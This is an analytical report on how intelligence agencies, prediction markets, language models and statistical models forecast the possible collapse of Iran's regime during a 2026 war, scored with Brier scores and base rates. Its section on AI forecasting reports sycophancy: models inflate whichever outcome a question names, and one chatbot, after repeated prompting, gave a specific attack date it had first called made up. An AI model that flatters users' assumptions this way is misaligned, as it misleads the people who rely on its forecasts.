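The Israeli assessment from March is much better documented. On 13 March the US embassy in Jerusalem circulated a cable about meetings with senior Israeli officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel urges Iranians to revolt but privately assesses they'll be 'slaughtered'* reports that The Washington Post reviewed the cable and two State Department officials verified it. The Israelis told US diplomats that the regime was "not cracking", was willing to "fight to the end" and would slaughter protesters who took to the streets. Israel was publicly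 encouraging an uprising at the time.

The Israelis made this judgement two weeks into the war rather than before it, and it comes from an American summary of what they said. But the cable also records that Israel had expected Khamenei's death to cause "more chaos" inside the regime, which makes it the best evidence that at least some Israeli officials had overestimated the strike's effect.

### What outside analysts expected

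Public forecasts disagreed just as much. Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* (2026) collects many of them. J.P. Morgan gave a 65% chance of either collapse or irreversible degradation, and nobody can yet say whether the damage to Iran is irreversible. Hanson's forecast on 21 March that the regime would fall in "two, three, four weeks" was easier to check, and it was wrong. A day earlier, Jafarov (2026) called collapse a question of when rather than if, a claim that can't be disproved however long the regime survives.

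Other analysts correctly judged that the regime was likely to survive. The political scientist Daniel Byman said on 11 March that regime change was "possible but unlikely". Manara Magazine's *Resistance as Ideology* (2026) argued that the regime would remain in power despite Khamenei's death. GZERO Media (2026) suggested on 6 March that the war could well end with the regime in power but much weaker and under severe economic strain, which fairly describes Iran in December.

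Specialists on Iran seem to have started out too pessimistic about the regime's chances. The consulting firm Wikistrat surveyed a panel of them on days 6, 13 and 30 of the war, asking them to rate the regime's durability from 1 to 10. The average rose from near the middle of the scale to 7.1. Wikistrat's *Iran Crisis Assessment III* (2026) concluded that specialists had underestimated Iran's institutional depth from the start. The third survey had only 11 respondents, though, and the ratings can't be given a Brier score because a durability rating of 5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of collapse.

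### What traders were betting on

Polymarket offered contracts with several deadlines on the regime's fall. The year-end contract, *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?*, resolves to "Yes" only if the regime is overthrown, collapses or otherwise stops governing by 31 December. There must also be a broad consensus in news reports that the regime's core structures have been dissolved, incapacitated or replaced by a fundamentally different system. The rules' examples of these structures are the supreme leader's office, the Guardian Council (which vets laws and election candidates) and the Guard's control under clerical authority.

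This is close to Geddes and colleagues' definition of the end of a regime, and a new supreme leader in the same office clearly doesn't meet it. The reference to clerical authority is less clear. A trader could argue that the clerics no longer control the regime, because the Guard helped choose Mojtaba Khamenei and run the war. A play-money market on the same question, reproduced by Mantic, avoids some of this ambiguity with a stricter rule. It requires both that the core institutions go and that the regime lose authority over most of the population, so a civil war like Syria's would not count by itself.

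Trading in the year-end contract had reached $9.6 million by mid-March, according to Polyguana's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?* (2026), and $17.8 million by mid-May. The 30 June contract was traded more heavily. Polyguana's *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?* (2026) gives a total of $15.6 million, and Polymarket's *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?* gives a later total of $39.5 million.

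These totals overstate how much money backed the price at any moment, because they count the same dollar again each time someone trades it. In mid-March, orders within 2% of the year-end contract's price came to only about $157,500, so one rich trader could have moved the price, at least briefly.

The first prices in the table come from Economist Writing Every Day's *Iran on Markets, Markets on Iran*, a blog post from the week after the strikes. The prices for 24 March come from Octagon AI, which summarises prediction markets. The most recent price comes from Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall by September 30?* (2026).

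| Date in 2026 | Deadline | Price | Brier score if the regime survives to the deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of March | 31 March | 13% | 0.017 | Economist Writing Every Day |
| First week of March | 31 December | 51% | 0.260 | Economist Writing Every Day |
| Mid-March | 30 June | 30% | 0.090 | Polyguana |
| Mid-March | 31 December | 38% | 0.144 | Polyguana |
| 24 March | 30 April | 16% | 0.026 | Octagon AI |
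| 24 March | 31 December | 42–45% | 0.176–0.203 | Octagon AI |
| 4 May | 31 December | 19% | 0.036 | Improve the News |
| Mid-May | 30 June | 5% | 0.003 | Polymarket |
| Mid-May | 31 December | 17% | 0.029 | Polymarket |
| 17 August | 30 September | 2% | 0.0004 | Orrery |

Small differences between these prices mean little. For example, the year-end contract was at 14% on 7 May after falling five points in a day, according to Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?*, and about a week later it had risen to 17%.

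By November, traders had turned to other questions. They gave a 54% chance that senior US and Iranian officials would meet by the end of the year (Petrov 2026, *US-Iran Meeting Odds Jump to 54% by Year-End*) and an 83.5% chance of a 14-day pause in US strikes by then (Mann 2026, *Iran Strike-Pause Odds Rise to 83.5%*).

### Bets on Khamenei were not bets on the regime

During the mass protests in January, traders bet on whether Khamenei would leave office. Around mid-month, Polymarket prices implied an 18% chance that he would leave by 31 January, 29% by 31 March and 45% by 30 June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Active Betting on Iran Regime Change on Polymarket* (2026). Markets put the chance that he would leave during 2026 at about 65%, according to Miller's *Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026).

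Forecasters who weren't betting money gave similar odds. About a week before the strikes, users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave a 45% chance that Ali Khamenei would flee Iran or cease to be supreme leader before 6 June 2026 (*Before 6 June 2026, will Ali Khamenei either flee Iran*, 2026).

These forecasts pointed the right way, since Khamenei ceased to be leader on 28 February. If death counts as leaving office, the 65% forecast scores 0.12, Good Judgment Open's 45% scores 0.31, and the 29% forecast for the end of March scores 0.50, a poor score. But the US exchange Kalshi didn't count death as leaving office. Its rule was that if Khamenei died, it would settle the contracts at their current prices. This angered some traders who had bet that he would go.

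Headlines in January described bets on Khamenei leaving office as bets on "regime change", but he left office and the regime stayed. A trader could reasonably have given a 65% chance to Khamenei leaving and a 10% chance to the regime falling.

Some traders may also have known about the strikes in advance. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, report a major spike in bets on war about an hour before the strikes. Advance knowledge of an attack would help predict its date, and perhaps Khamenei's death, but it would be much less useful for predicting whether his colleagues could hold the state together afterwards.

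### Scoring the prices

The scores for every deadline up to 30 September are final. Traders gave a 13% chance that the regime would fall in March, which scores 0.13² = 0.017. That is close to the perfect score of 0, but a 5% forecast would have scored better, at 0.0025.

The 51% forecast will score 0.51² = 0.26 if the regime is still standing on 31 December and 0.49² = 0.24 if it has fallen by then. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecast this close to 50% can only do about 0.01 better or worse.

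The base rates available on 28 February suggested a starting estimate of 10% to 15% for collapse within a year. A 12% forecast would score 0.014 if the regime stands on 31 December and 0.774 if it falls. That forecast would beat the market's 51% by a wide margin if the regime survives, but lose by an even wider one if the regime falls. Over many similar cases, the forecast closer to the true frequency gets the better average score, so 51% would beat 12% only if regimes in Iran's position fell more than about 31% of the time.

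### Was 51% too high?

A probability over ten months is hard to compare with yearly base rates, so it helps to convert both to monthly rates. A 51% chance of falling leaves a 49% chance of surviving ten months. If the monthly chance of falling, h, is constant, then

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.49

h = 1 − 0.49^(1/10) ≈ 0.069

or about 7% a month. The same calculation can be applied to the base rates, treating "by the following year" as 12 months.

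| Reference class or forecast | Chance over a year | Chance per month |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary regime, ordinary year | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Any autocracy, ordinary year | 5% | 0.4% |
| Autocracy whose leader died naturally | 13% | 1.2% |
| Autocracy whose leader left in any other way | 57% | 6.8% |
| Polymarket, first week of March | 58% | 6.9% |

Traders in effect treated Iran like a country whose leader had just lost power in a coup or revolution. Unlike Iran's regime, many regimes in those cases were already falling when the leader left.

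In a 2025 discussion at Sentinel, a group of forecasters who track global risks, one forecaster began with a base rate for regime change of 2% to 4% a year in countries around Iran. Because of recent events, he raised his estimate for Iran to 25% by the end of that year, but he thought that going from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 would be too much. Even 25% was on the high side, in the sense that the regime survived 2025. Economist Writing Every Day also said that most prices on leaders losing office were too high, before anyone knew how the year would turn out.

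The best defence of the 51% is that the war could have gone differently. In early March, Polymarket traders saw a 60% chance that US troops would enter Iran during the year. A few special forces soldiers would have been enough to settle that contract, so it wasn't a forecast of invasion, but an invasion was possible. Suppose a trader gave a 25% chance to a full invasion that was certain to topple the regime, and otherwise a 35% chance of collapse, the top of the range that the base rates could justify. The total is

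0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

So 51% wasn't absurd, but reaching it required a high estimate for both the invasion and the collapse without one.

The price fell mostly because traders lowered their estimates of the danger, and only slightly because fewer months remained. If they had still put the monthly risk at 7% in early May, with eight months to go, the year-end price would have been about 43%. It was 19%, which implies a monthly risk of about 2.6%. The fall wasn't steady, since the price was higher on 24 March than it had been in mid-March, after the Israelis had privately told US diplomats that the regime was holding.

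The regime's survival is only weak evidence that the market was biased. An observer who initially thought the true chance of collapse was equally likely to be 51% or 12% should, after seeing the regime survive the year, put about 64% on the 12% figure. Luck would become a poor explanation only after about five separate regimes, each given a 51% chance of collapse, had all survived. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.49⁵, or about 3%.

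Good Judgment Open's crowd put the chance of Khamenei's departure at slightly less than even, and he was gone within days. So the January bets also don't show that forecasters always expect too much upheaval.

### Bad forecasts or a bad choice of forecast?

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that American leaders had an accurate forecast but acted on a more optimistic one. Netanyahu argued in Washington in early February that Iran's regime would soon be too weak to retaliate and might collapse. CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly called the regime-change scenario "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with a profanity. The article calls what followed "permission capture", in which accurate intelligence loses influence because the president prefers advice that allows him to act.

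Analysts in Israel's military intelligence service doubted that civilians would rise up while under bombardment, and Barnea's predecessor, Yossi Cohen, had concluded that efforts to spark a revolt were unlikely to succeed. Netanyahu nevertheless backed Barnea's approach and, according to Ynet, was later frustrated that the unrest hadn't happened.

This explanation is persuasive for the two governments, but it has weaknesses. Nearly all the accounts of these debates come from anonymous officials who spoke after the regime had survived its first week. By then, the plan's doubters had good reason to talk, and its supporters to keep quiet or blame someone else. The former Israeli officials who spoke to SpyTalk, for instance, described the CIA as a full partner in the plan. Timing is also a problem, because the National Intelligence Council finished its report about two weeks after Netanyahu made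 his case, and the White House wouldn't say whether Trump had been briefed on it before he approved the attack.

Starting a war also doesn't prove that a leader expected the enemy regime to collapse. The White House listed other goals, including destroying Iran's missiles and navy, and a member of Israel's security cabinet said every day of weakening the regime was a gain. A leader with those goals might attack even if he thought the chance of collapse was only 10%. But Trump told Iranians at the start of the war that their government would be "yours to take", which suggests he thought the chance was considerably higher.

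Some of the forecasts were bad. Barnea's probably was, at least in the version that predicted a revolt within days, and *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* suggests that it may prove to be a grave intelligence error. The same article argues that both countries were much better at finding Iranian leaders than at learning what those leaders planned to do. A president's preference for good news cannot explain why Polymarket's traders and Wikistrat's specialists, who had no war to justify, also underestimated the regime's chances of survival at first.

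The analysts at the National Intelligence Council did better by considering Iran's procedures for succession and the lack of an opposition strong enough to seize power. Suzanne Maloney, an Iran scholar at the Brookings Institution, also said in March that no other force in Iran could confront what remained of the regime, and neither argument depended on Iran being decentralised.

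## Do AI systems predict collapse too readily?

In the first week of the Iran war, five language models generally rated it unlikely that air strikes would bring down the regime. They rated other upheavals as more likely, giving on average about even odds that a rebel army would form inside Iran. This evidence is thin, but it doesn't support the claim that AI systems predict collapse too readily. No known document supports the popular story that the US military's AI simulations predicted a quick collapse.

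### What the models expected in the first week

Language models are hard to test on past events because they may have learned the outcomes in training, and telling them to pretend they don't know doesn't reliably work. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by testing five models on a war that began after developers had finished training them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

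The 11 moments ran from 27 February, the day before the strikes, to 6 March. For each one, the researchers gathered articles that 12 news outlets had published by then. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the researchers dropped the oldest when it became too large. Every model received the same articles and one question at a time, and had to end its answer with a probability. The 42 checkable questions covered topics such as Iranian retaliation, NATO's involvement and gas prices. The researchers also asked five broader questions at all 11 moments, including how the war would end.

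On 27 February, all five models predicted a fairly quick settlement and described the American military build-up mainly as pressure on Iran to negotiate. After Khamenei's death, they didn't predict that Iran would be paralysed. Several models predicted that an untested successor would need to look strong and so would be more likely to escalate. From 1 March, nearly all the answers about how the war would end described clean regime change through air power as highly unlikely.

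The models' timetables varied in accuracy. In the first days of March, most of the models predicted that the heaviest fighting would pause within about four to eight weeks, and the ceasefire came after five and a half. GPT-5.4's estimate of one to three weeks was too short. On 6 March, Gemini predicted that hostilities would cease within three to six months, but the two sides were still exchanging strikes in November.

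When the models misjudged Iran's cohesion, they tended to underestimate it. On 6 March, Claude wrote that a leadership vacuum had left nobody with clear authority to negotiate, and Kimi wrote that Iran faced a potential civil war. Gemini argued that a ceasefire order would be hard to carry out because local commanders could act on their own under mosaic defence. But the April ceasefire largely held at first, so Gemini had overestimated how decentralised Iran was.

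Some of the apparent foresight about Khamenei's death is suspect, because later news seems to have leaked into the articles. When asked whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes, Claude mentioned Khamenei's death, the appointment of his son Mojtaba and Iranian missile attacks on US bases. The Assembly of Experts didn't choose Mojtaba until 8 March. This may have happened because news sites often update a page without changing its original date. The other four models' answers to the same question show no knowledge of these later events.

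Claude also mentioned Mojtaba's appointment in an answer that Li and colleagues quote as evidence that the models didn't equate the leader's death with collapse. A forecaster who knows that a successor is in office also knows that the regime has survived its first big test, so this answer is weaker evidence than GPT-5.4's, which treated the succession as unsettled and still predicted that Iran would retaliate.

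### The odds of revolt and other shocks

Li and colleagues published scores for the 42 questions instead of the probabilities themselves. The score for each answer is

score = 1 − |p − y|

where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing, in mid-March, and 0 if it had not. For an event that hadn't happened, the probability is therefore 1 minus the score. The table converts four of the scores, on the assumption that the researchers recorded none of these events as having happened.

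| Event | Lowest probability | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran withdraws from non-proliferation commitments | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| The United States deploys ground forces | 55% | 62% | 70% |
| A rebel army forms inside Iran | 22% | 49% | 65% |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons | 3% | 9% | 15% |

None of the study's 42 questions was about whether the regime would fall, so the rebel army figure is the closest it has to a forecast of collapse. That figure hardly depends on the assumption, since the average would be 51% if the researchers had recorded that a rebel army formed. Either way, it is close to the 51% that Polymarket's traders gave the regime's fall that week, but the two forecasts concern different events. A regime can fight rebels for years and survive, or fall to a coup without a rebel army.

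The question of whether the conflict "could" trigger a rebel army also had no deadline, so a model might reasonably have answered about the next few years. The researchers waited at least a week before scoring each question by what had happened. They acknowledge that a different window could change some of the results.

The wording of the non-proliferation question caused a similar problem. Claude wrote that Iran was unlikely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty formally, but its score implies a 66% chance that Iran would withdraw from its "commitments". That figure presumably includes lesser steps, such as shutting out inspectors. Gemini's 95% is harder to justify this way, because Gemini argued that a regime fighting for survival would see the treaty itself as a liability.

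The models' answers to the leadership questions were more cautious. On average, they gave about a 79% probability that the new leadership would escalate instead of negotiating, assuming the researchers recorded that it did. Their average probability that the succession would trigger protests or other unrest was either 64% or 36%, because the researchers don't report how they recorded that outcome.

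The models' overall score of 0.72 means that their probabilities missed the outcomes by 28 percentage points on average. They did better on economic questions (0.79) than on leadership and political signalling (0.67). Li and colleagues call this score "calibration consistency", but it doesn't measure calibration, and it rewards exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% scores an average of

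0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

while one who says 100% averages 0.70. The Brier score, for which lower is better, favours the honest forecaster by 0.21 to 0.30.

The researchers asked each model each question only once, so they couldn't measure how much its answers would vary between attempts. The five models' forecasts, like the traders', all concern a single war, and stronger models now exist.

### Drama or the status quo?

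World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* offers a more direct forecast of collapse. Alex de Waal, a research professor at Tufts University, asked Claude to write a memo advising the president on an attack that began with killing the supreme leader, using only material public by 26 February. Claude gave these probabilities:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
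| Rapid political collapse | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate and hardline consolidation | 35–45% |
| Deal with factions of the Guard, as in Venezuela | "Speculative", with no number |

The figure for collapse happens to match the starting estimate that historical base rates support. Events then followed a mixture of the second and third scenarios. The memo also warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz early in the war.

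But de Waal ran this test after the war had begun. He checked that all the memo's sources dated from 26 February or earlier. That doesn't rule out hindsight, because a system with access to later news could still pick the older sources that turned out to be right. His prompt also asked for the risks of attacking, including Iranian retaliation, which may have made the memo more pessimistic. The 10–15% figure covers only a rapid collapse, and a regime that fell slowly during a long war would belong to the second scenario.

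On this evidence, a model can give a low probability of collapse and high probabilities of escalation in the same crisis. These forecasts can be consistent, because a regime whose war is escalating isn't necessarily close to falling. The war spread quickly to the Gulf states and to shipping, so a forecaster who always predicted calm would have done badly in early March.

A 2025 study by Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, cited by Li and colleagues, found that models usually revise their forecasts too little when new information arrives, and do so inconsistently. This could bias a forecast of collapse in either direction. A forecast that starts at 10% might stay too low after army commanders begin to defect, while one that starts at 50% might stay too high after an orderly succession.

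### How the models compare with expert forecasters

Current AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as good human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which bots built on language models answer the same questions as professional human forecasters. The bots usually search for news, and many combine several models or several runs of one model.

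In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of 0.26 points for that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

These results describe only the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. A military planner who types a question into an ordinary chatbot isn't using a system comparable to the ten best bots.

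Few of the questions resemble a forecast of collapse. Metaculus's typical examples are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell its shares by March. In spring, the bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for a question about collapse, and slightly better on numerical questions. But the comparison included only 63 yes-or-no questions and 21 numerical ones, so the difference may be luck.

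Metaculus also instructs its own bots to consider what would happen if nothing changed, and tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to this outcome "since the world changes slowly most of the time". The bots' performance therefore doesn't show whether a model would favour the status quo without being told to. Such an instruction would improve forecasts for most leadership strikes, since most groups and regimes survive them in the short run, but it would make them worse in the rare case where the regime was about to fall.

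A second benchmark supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that AI systems had likely matched people chosen for their outstanding forecasting records, though the institute had last collected forecasts from those people in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, arguing that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, whereas a disciplined human can refuse to overreact to dramatic news.

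Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, and it admits that its experience with language models is a small sample. Its objection still matters for Iran, because a bot that copied Polymarket's odds in early March would have repeated any overestimate the traders made of the danger to the regime.

### Agreeing with the question

Language models tend to produce answers that match their users' views, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A planner who asks how quickly a regime will fall once its leader is dead has already assumed that it will fall. The model's answer may reflect that assumption, and the planner may then treat the answer as independent support for it.

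No study discussed here measures how much this inflates forecasts of collapse. The scores from 27 February contain a hint, though. One question asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran, and a separate one asked whether it could prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. Since the strikes came the next day, the scores convert to these probabilities:

| Model | Strikes on Iran | Sanctions or diplomacy over military action | Total |
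|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% | 135% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% | 140% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% | 140% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% | 126% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% | 126% |

All five totals are well above 100%. A total slightly above 100% would be defensible, because Washington could have put diplomacy first for a few weeks and then attacked. The most likely explanation is that each answer overstated the probability of whichever outcome the question named. If so, asking whether a regime will fall would produce a higher probability of collapse than asking whether it will survive and subtracting the answer from 100%. Anyone can check for this by asking both questions in separate conversations.

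Repeated questions can have a similar effect. Before the war, The Jerusalem Post pressed several chatbots to name the date of an American attack on Iran. Claude refused at first and warned that any specific date would be made up. With no new information, it later gave odds of 40% to 45% for a limited strike followed by a pause, and after another prompt it named the weekend of 7 and 8 March. The attack came a week earlier.

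### Did military AI predict a quick collapse?

According to a widely repeated story, the US military ran AI simulations that projected a rapid collapse in Iran, and American leaders believed them. *Was the Iran War Caused by AI Psychosis?*, an automatically updated web page, gives a typical version. It says the war failed to produce a "predicted regime collapse" and blames AI targeting and simulations for overconfident, sycophantic intelligence.

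No known document or named official supports this story. It may have grown out of real reports that the military used AI for other kinds of simulations. The Soufan Center (2026) reported in early March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, cites unnamed "declassified documents" about simulated strike scenarios, but its most colourful example is about the route Khamenei might take to try to escape, not who would govern Iran after his death.

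A classified AI forecast of collapse could still exist. According to The Soufan Center, Palantir's military software lets analysts question a language model, and an analyst may well have asked whether the regime would fall. But the optimistic forecasts on record came from people, chiefly Mossad's director and Israel's prime minister. Those forecasts are enough to explain Washington's hopes without any simulation.

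The AI system that the military is known to have relied on, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is used for targeting rather than forecasting. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the next steps at a Palantir conference in March. Maven helps to identify a target, finds the unit best placed to attack it, and proposes a direction of attack and a weapon. After the strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

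AI's main effect is to speed up the planning of strikes. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon needed 2,000 people to plan about 20,000 strikes in the 2003 Iraq war, but that by 2020 twenty soldiers using Maven could do the same amount of work. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran and more than 13,000 before the April ceasefire.

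None of these functions produces a probability that a regime will fall. Maven comes closest when it ranks targets, including senior commanders, by strategic importance, because any such ranking depends on an assumption about what the enemy can't do without. But even the top-ranked commander may have a deputy who takes over the same day, as the Guard's commander did.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the same distinction. Quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he said that the military uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't assess whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". On this account, the overconfidence came from the people who read the strike totals, and even a perfectly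 calibrated model of regime collapse would have helped only if someone had used it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of generative AI, blames the technology more directly in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. He argues that generative AI lacks a robust model of the world, handles situations unlike its past data poorly, and flatters its users. He suggests that senior officials may have been swayed by the flattery. He offers little evidence that AI shaped American strategy, only an unnamed diplomat's remark, which he paraphrases from memory, and the presumption that the United States must have used AI for strategy.

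His second argument also fits poorly with how models behaved in tests. The war was new to all five models that Li and colleagues studied, yet they still predicted that bombing was unlikely to change the regime. A comment under Marcus's post, apparently from a reader, gives another counterexample. Just before the war, the commenter asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek how likely the Trump administration was to replace Iran's regime with one it found tolerable, and DeepSeek put the odds at "basically zero". This anecdote proves little, especially as people are more likely to report a chatbot's successes after the event. But the commenter at least describes seeing a specific forecast, and no one has done that for the simulations.

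The Iranian regime was still in power in July. By then, according to Axios's sources, the head of Central Command had told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

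## How accurate are statistical models of regime collapse?

Statistical models are fairly good at ranking countries by their risk of collapse, but most countries near the top of the ranking survive. In the best-known test, a model issued 251 warnings over ten years, and serious instability followed 18 of them. The main models also leave out leadership strikes, so their probabilities describe a country as it was before its leader died.

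### How the models work

The modeller starts with a table in which each row covers one country in one year or month. The columns hold facts known at the time, such as regime type, infant mortality or the number of recent protests. A final column records 1 if the event of interest followed and 0 if it did not. A computer finds the weights that best separate the 1s from the 0s, then applies them to each country's latest row to produce a probability.

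The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, built the model with which later researchers usually compare their own. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, expected to need a complicated model but needed only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies split into hostile factions as in full autocracies. The US government has used the Task Force's forecasting models since about 2005, according to slides by Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy.

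The model forecasts the start of a civil war, a genocide or an "adverse regime change" two years ahead. The last category includes the collapse of central authority and sharp moves away from democracy, but excludes peaceful transitions to democracy. It therefore differs from this report's definition of collapse. For example, the researchers recorded an adverse regime change in Iran in 2004, although the Islamic Republic stayed in power.

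A second group of models forecasts irregular leadership changes, in which a leader gains or loses power outside the country's rules, as in a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, used monthly data on up to 168 countries, which had 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. One equation in their method estimates whether a country is at risk, using slow-moving features such as wealth, and the other estimates how soon a change will come if it is, using faster signals such as protests. If a country has a 20% chance of being at risk, and at-risk countries have a 5% chance of an irregular change this month, the country's probability for the month is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%.

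They built seven of these models around different themes and combined them, weighting each by its past performance. The model of unrest spreading from neighbouring countries got about two-thirds of the weight, and one of conflict inside the government got most of the rest. They then produced regular six-month forecasts for the Task Force, some within five days of the start of the forecast period (Ward and Beger 2017, *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*).

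Coup forecasters often draw on REIGN, a dataset on rulers, elections and irregular changes of power. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* describes forecasts for 2020 that combined REIGN with data on ethnic politics, democracy and development. The forecasts used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One Earth Future, the organisation behind REIGN, also produced forecasts through a project called CoupCast. CoupCast's estimates in the original REIGN files stop at August 2021, and its new directors planned a relaunch for spring 2025.

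V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy, forecasts whether a country will drop at least one step on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* averages three machine-learning models that use more than 400 variables. The latest forecasts on its site cover 2022 and 2023.

### Accuracy on years the models had not seen

A model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the useful test is on data the modellers held back. Goldstone and colleagues tested how their model would have performed for an analyst who had it in 1994. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model's weights from earlier data only and ranked every country that was free of major conflict. They counted the top fifth of each ranking as warnings.

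| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model caught 86% of the outbreaks and correctly passed over 81% of the stable cases. But only 7% of its warnings came true.

This test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers chose its four inputs using data up to 2003, which covered most of the test years. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) later found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Statisticians call this problem distribution shift, and adding more data from the old period doesn't fix it.

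Papers on the other models usually report a score called the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Event | Roughly how common | Score on held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues | Irregular leadership change | 2% of countries a year | AUC 0.84, by month |
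| V-Dem | Drop to a less democratic type of regime | 4% of countries over two years | AUC 0.85, 2010–2019 |

The first score depends on very few events. Beger and colleagues' test period contained eight country-months with an irregular leadership change and 3,764 without one. Their model classified 99.2% of the months correctly, but predicting no change in every month would have been right 99.8% of the time. The researchers warn about this problem and give more useful figures. At their chosen cut-off, the model caught about a quarter of the changes, and about half its warnings fell within six months of a change.

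V-Dem also reports a score that gives no credit for easy predictions about stable countries. The score is roughly the share of warnings that come true, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. The models scored 0.45, compared with 0.04 for a forecaster who gives every country the average risk. This is a real improvement, but correctly predicting a slide from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy under the same president counts as a success, even though that change is much smaller than the fall of a regime.

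### Why most warnings don't come true

Suppose a model covers 160 countries and 2% of them collapse in a year, which is 3.2 countries. The model correctly classifies 80% of the collapses and 80% of the rest. It therefore flags

0.80 × 3.2 ≈ 2.6 countries that collapse

0.20 × 156.8 ≈ 31.4 countries that don't

for a total of about 34. A flagged country has a 7.5% chance of collapse, almost the same as in Goldstone and colleagues' test. The false alarms outnumber the hits because there are so many stable countries for the model to be wrong about.

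Flagged countries still face 15 times the risk of collapse of unflagged ones, which have about a 0.5% chance. A government could use the list to decide where to send more diplomats. But a reader who treats each warning as a prediction that the regime will fall would mistakenly count 31 of them as failures.

Giving all 34 flagged countries a 100% chance of collapse and all others 0% produces an average Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better). That is about ten times worse than ignoring the model and giving every country 2%, which scores 0.0196. Using the list properly, with 7.5% for flagged countries and 0.5% for the rest, scores 0.0188, slightly better than ignoring the model.

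How often warnings come true depends heavily on the base rate. In general,

share of warnings that come true = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, s is the share of collapses that the model catches and c is the share of survivors it correctly passes over. The table keeps s and c at 80% and changes only the reference class.

| Reference class | Base rate | Share of warnings that come true |
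|---|---|---|
| All countries, one year | 2% | 7.5% |
| Autocracies whose leader has just died naturally | 13% | 37% |
| Militant groups, two years after a strike | 20% | 50% |

False alarms would therefore be a much smaller problem for a model built for the period after a leader's death. But prediction would be harder, because the cases would exclude the stable democracies that raise a model's score in a worldwide ranking. None of the tests described above shows that a model can reach 80% on such cases.

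### Are the probabilities too high?

AUC measures how well a model ranks countries by risk, but not whether its probabilities are accurate. If a modeller doubled every probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the model would predict twice as many collapses. Calibration has to be checked separately, by comparing the predicted probabilities with how often regimes collapse, and this takes years because collapses are so rare.

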